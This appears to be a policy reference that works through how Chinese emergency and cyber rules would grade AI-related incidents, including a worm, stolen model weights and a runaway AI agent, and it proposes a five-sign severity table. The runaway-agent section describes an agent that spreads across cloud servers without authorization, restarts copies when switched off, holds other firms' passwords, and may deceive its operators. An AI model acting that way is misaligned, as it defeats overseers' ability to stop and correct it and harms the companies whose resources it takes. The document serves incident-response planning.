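Chinese authorities issued at least two notices. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform rated the flaws "super-critical" (超危) and listed going offline among its stopgap measures, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部NVDB发布关于防范PHP远程代码执行超危漏洞的风险提示* (2026). The National Cybersecurity Notification Center (国家网络安全通报中心) published the other, *PHP远程代码执行高危漏洞预警* (2026). Neither notice has a warning color or a severity grade. A rating of the flaws and a list of measures were enough for Chinese companies to start work.

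SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks succeeded but mass attacks did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this partly to confidential repairs made in advance at the largest web hosts and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

The two cases differ most in who could end the danger. Tencent blocked the worm for everyone from its own servers. Fixing the PHP flaw depended on the owners of millions of websites, and one security researcher expected a complete cleanup to take months or even years, according to 袁 (2026), in *PHP安全漏洞曝光后 黑客攻击激增*.

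### How fast an outbreak crosses the thresholds

Suppose someone had released the WeChat worm. If it controls *N* accounts and the number doubles every *d* hours, the number of hours until it reaches a threshold *T* is

*d* × log2(*T*/*N*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Going from 1,000 accounts to 10 million is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. At 3 hours each, they take about 40 hours.

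The next table starts from 1,000 accounts and uses the cyber thresholds for leaked personal information, since whoever controls an account can read its messages. The figures are illustrative because Calif's demonstration gives no doubling time for a real network.

| Doubling time | 1 million people (large) | 10 million (major) | 100 million (especially major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
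| 1 hour | 10 hours | 13 hours | 17 hours |
| 3 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours | 50 hours |
| 12 hours | 5 days | 6.6 days | 8.3 days |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 13 days | 17 days |

While the outbreak affects fewer than 1 million people, it is general on this measure, and the operator probably has no duty to report it. Once it becomes large, an ordinary operator has four hours to report it. If the worm doubles every 3 hours, the report could arrive as late as hour 34, when the worm controls 2.5 million accounts. If it doubles every hour, the report could arrive as late as hour 14, when the worm controls 16 million accounts and the incident is already major. If it doubles every 10 minutes, the worm would run out of WeChat accounts about two hours before the deadline.

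Real growth would slow earlier, because more and more of each victim's contacts would already have the worm. The formula works best at the start of an outbreak, when it is also most useful to officials.

Two counts are enough to estimate *d*. If investigators find 1,000 hijacked accounts at 09:00 and 1,600 at 11:00, *d* is 2 / log2(1.6), or just under 3 hours. But the estimate is sensitive to counting errors. If the true figure at 11:00 were 10 percent higher or lower, *d* would be 2.5 or 3.8 hours, and the worm would reach 10 million accounts after 33 or 51 hours. Errors that affect both counts equally matter much less. If there were twice as many accounts each time, *d* would be the same and the worm would reach the threshold only one doubling time sooner.

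### Stolen weights

Suppose an AI company in Shanghai discovers on Monday that someone copied the weights of an unreleased model over the weekend. In the company's tests, the model had crossed a red line for biological danger when its safeguards were removed. The original file is still in place, all services work, and nobody seems to have used the copy.

The casualty thresholds give no grade, because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. If a laboratory had lost a vial of plague bacteria, that event would have been graded especially major under the lost-pathogen clause, even if nobody was hurt.

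Under the cyber reporting measures, the theft should count as an incident because it harms data security. It involves no outage and no personal information, so its grade depends only on the economic loss. Suppose the model cost 300 million yuan to train. If officials accept this sum as the direct loss, the theft is especially major. If they reason that the company still has its model, the direct loss is close to zero and the theft is general. This accounting decision, which has nothing to do with biology, would determine whether the theft gets the highest grade or the lowest. Regulators could avoid having to make it by classing such weights as core data in advance.

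A provider that followed the generative AI guide would get similarly conflicting grades. The stolen data is extremely important, which points to Level 1 or 2, but the business loss and social harm so far point to Level 4.

Red is the obvious warning color. An epidemic could cause so much loss that, under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of one justifies moderately expensive precautions. Officials could ask cloud companies to search for the file, ask makers of custom DNA to check orders more strictly, and put disease laboratories on alert. Ending the warning would be difficult, because a copy of the file could sit on a hard drive for years. Officials could lower the color once the precautions were in place, but the danger would be as great as before.

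### An agent that keeps running

The third case is a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book trucks. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, its engineers find the agent running without authorization on 40 rented servers at two cloud companies. When they switch off one copy, new ones start elsewhere. By noon it is on 160 servers, so the number is doubling every hour and a half. At that rate, it would pass 10,000 by about 21:00.

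So far the only measurable harm is the unpaid rent. At 20 yuan per server per hour, 160 servers cost 3,200 yuan an hour. That makes the event general at most under the casualty thresholds, and general under the cyber thresholds. If growth continued at the same pace, the total bill would reach 5 million yuan, the cyber threshold for a large incident, about 14 hours after noon, when the agent would be on roughly 116,000 servers. A real agent would probably run out of money or available servers long before that, but the example shows that financial loss is a poor measure of severity in the early hours.

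The generative AI guide may not apply, because the freight company uses the agent internally. If the company used the guide anyway, the lack of visible harm would suggest Level 4.

At 13:00, investigators discover that the agent has working passwords for the booking systems of six other freight companies. It could disrupt deliveries across a whole region, so an orange warning would be reasonable. If they found that it could also operate the cranes at a major port, they would have a good case for red. Officials would probably take the event seriously in either case. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an investor says that the effect of unsupervised agents on cybersecurity "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns.

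### A provisional grading table

In all three cases, investigators could learn something useful on the first day, well before they had victims to count. The table below scores five observable signs from 1 to 4. It was created for this reference and no Chinese authority uses it. The cutoffs are judgment calls that real exercises would probably change.

| Sign | 1 (general) | 2 (large) | 3 (major) | 4 (especially major) |
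|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained or demonstrated | No sensitive data or systems | Sensitive systems at one organization | Sensitive systems at several organizations | Critical infrastructure, or the accounts of 100 million people |
| Capability tier, without safeguards | Low or moderate | Considerable | Major | Extremely serious |
| Spread rate | No growth | Doubles in more than 24 hours | Doubles in more than 3 and up to 24 hours | Doubles in 3 hours or less |
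| Ability to stop or recall it | Contained, with every copy accounted for | One company can do it alone | Several organizations must act | Nobody can do it reliably |
| Time left before serious harm | More than 30 days | More than 7 and up to 30 days | 1 to 7 days | Less than 1 day |

Access and capability indicate how much harm is possible. The other three signs indicate how hard the event is to contain. The grade is the lower of the two results:

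grade = min(max(access, capability), max(spread, stopping, time))

An event therefore gets a high grade only if it could do great harm and is poorly contained. A harmless joke program that spreads to a million phones in a day is graded general, and so is a dangerous model in a well-guarded laboratory. If the formula took the highest of the five scores instead, both would be graded especially major.

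For the worm before Tencent's fix, access scores 4. It was not spreading, and Tencent could stop it alone, which scores 2. Officials would have had to guess how soon criminals might find the same flaw, and a guess of a few weeks also scores 2. The worm's grade is therefore large, if officials count a working worm held by people who mean no harm as an event. If someone had released it and it had doubled every 3 hours, it would have been graded especially major when it reached its first 1,000 accounts, about 50 hours before it reached that grade under the cyber thresholds.

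The stolen weights score 4 for both capability and stopping. Suppose the agent's capability tier is considerable, which scores 2. At noon it has access to one company's booking system, which also scores 2, so the event is graded large despite the agent's rapid spread. The passwords found at 13:00 raise the access score to 3 and the grade to major.

| Method | Worm in the laboratory | Worm released, 1,000 accounts | Stolen weights | Agent at 13:00 |
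|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty thresholds | No grade | General at most | No grade | General at most |
| Cyber thresholds | No grade | General | General, or especially major if the training cost counts as a loss | General |
| Generative AI guide | Level 4 at most | Level 4 at most | Between Level 1 and Level 4 | Level 4 at most |
| Warning color | Red | Red | Red, with no clear end | Orange |
| Five signs | Large | Especially major | Especially major | Major |

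### False alarms

The PHP flaws show how the five signs could produce a grade that is too high. On October 21, attackers with a working method could have reached government and banking sites within hours. Access and time would both have scored 4, which would have made the event especially major, but the mass attacks never came. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

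The grade looks more reasonable given what people expected that day. Thomas Caspers, the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster, and Whittaker admits to expecting a wave of hacks. The precautions were also fairly easy to reverse, since many government sites were back by October 22.

Officials can limit this kind of error by counting successful break-ins instead of attempts. Cloudflare's figures imply that attempts rose roughly a hundredfold in about two hours, doubling every 18 minutes. The spread rate scores 4 if it is based on those attempts, but it scored 1 based on confirmed break-ins.

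They could also let each initial grade expire after 24 hours unless they renew it and name the sign that still justifies it. On October 22, they could have said that serious harm no longer seemed likely within hours. Many organizations still had to repair their sites, so the stopping score would have stayed at 3 and the grade would have fallen one step, to major. A larger drop would have been hard to defend after one quiet day, because Amazon had found some exploitation before the announcement and a hacked company may not notice for weeks.

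### Developers who want a low grade

To get a lower grade, a developer has to lower every score in one of the two groups. Possible harm depends on only two signs, so a developer would gain most by giving false figures for those. A regulator that already has the model's test results can check the capability score, and the owners of the affected systems can check what the agent reached.

A company can easily understate the spread rate without lying. If it counts copies of its agent once a day, it will not notice that they double every hour. Officials could remove the incentive not to measure by giving a 3 to every sign the developer leaves unmeasured.

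But this rule would help hoaxers. An extortionist could claim by email to have a model's weights, and the event would be graded major until the developer disproved the claim. Officials should confirm at least one sign of possible harm and one sign of poor containment before they fill in the rest with 3s. Small companies with weak monitoring would still get high severity grades more often than they deserved.

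### When the evidence is in dispute

Tencent took 42 days from Calif's report to confirm that attackers could have used the WeChat flaw. Its servers had blocked the attack a week earlier. If officials had waited for Tencent's confirmation, they would have graded the danger after it was over. Calif caused some of the delay by holding back its working attacks until September 3.

Experts disagreed about the PHP flaws too. On October 21, the head of the PHP Foundation said it had seen no working attack. But Matt Suiche of Tolmo, a security startup, said his team had built one in less than a day, according to Constantin. One working demonstration should count for more than many failed attempts, because it takes only one capable attacker to exploit a flaw. Regulators could settle the question within hours by asking for a demonstration in front of their own experts.

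Other disputes have no such test. In the worm example, a 10 percent counting error is enough to move the doubling time across the 3-hour cutoff, so one honest team could score the spread rate as 3 and another as 4. Using the higher score until the next daily review would be safer but would cause some false alarms.

An agent may also deceive the people trying to stop it. Somani and colleagues list deception among the warning signs researchers have found in advanced models, but the five signs do not measure it. If an agent has restarted once after its operators thought they had shut it down, officials should keep the stopping score at 3 or higher until an outside team has checked.

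Somani and colleagues also found no consensus on the best warning signs for loss of control. A different group of experts might reasonably replace one or two of the five.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Stolen weights would keep a stopping score of 4 indefinitely, so the event would still be graded especially major long after responders had run out of things to do. The State Council cannot run an emergency response for years because of a file that may never be found. Officials could keep the grade on record, since it would still determine who investigates, and lower the response level once the searches and extra checks were in place.

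A grade that expires after a day without new activity has the opposite weakness, because officials can't tell a thief who is waiting six months from one who has lost interest. When nobody can get a system back, officials should not lower the grade just because they have seen no activity.

Under the same scores, a developer deliberately publishing the weights of a model in the highest tier would also be an especially major event. That grade is awkward, since no one would have broken in and perhaps no law would have been broken. But the possible harm is at least as great as after a theft, because more people would have the weights.

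### A high grade or a red warning

Officials who want to act early can either assign a high initial grade and lower it later, or issue a red warning and leave the grade open until they know more.

| | High initial grade | Red warning, grade left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it for a cyber incident | The operator, in its first report | The national cyber emergency office |
| Who takes command | In principle, the province | No automatic change |
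| What it triggers | A high response level under plans that tie the two together | Precautions such as standby teams |
| Effect on the company | Possible penalties if its neglect led to an event graded large or above | No penalty that depends on the color |
| How it ends | Officials revise the grade | Facts show that the danger has passed |

A high grade gives someone the authority to act, but the company has a reason to fight it. Its lawyers could spend the first day disputing the grade when its engineers should be sharing logs. A red warning makes cooperation easier because it does not label the event or its culprit. But people can ignore a warning, as Zhengzhou's leaders did in 2021.

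For the WeChat worm, the red warning would have been better than a severity grade. Only Tencent could fix the flaw quickly, so a provincial commander would have had little to do, and a grade would have described an event that had not happened. A warning also suits the PHP flaws, provided it comes with specific instructions, like the industry ministry's list.

The theft of the weights should get a high initial grade, because police, cloud companies and health authorities would all have to act on the same day, and somebody must be in charge of them. A red warning alone would not settle who that is, and officials would struggle to justify ever cancelling it.

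The response depends on whether someone who is able and willing to stop the danger still controls it. If so, a warning gives that person time to act. If the danger has already escaped, officials need a commander more than an accurate grade, which they can correct the next day.

The runaway agent is close to this line, because the two cloud companies might still be able to stop it together. At noon, officials could send both companies a red warning with orders to block new copies, although orange would fit the evidence better. They could then set the initial grade at 13:00, when they learned about the passwords. If they spent three hours deciding on the grade before warning anyone, the agent would spread from 160 servers to 640.
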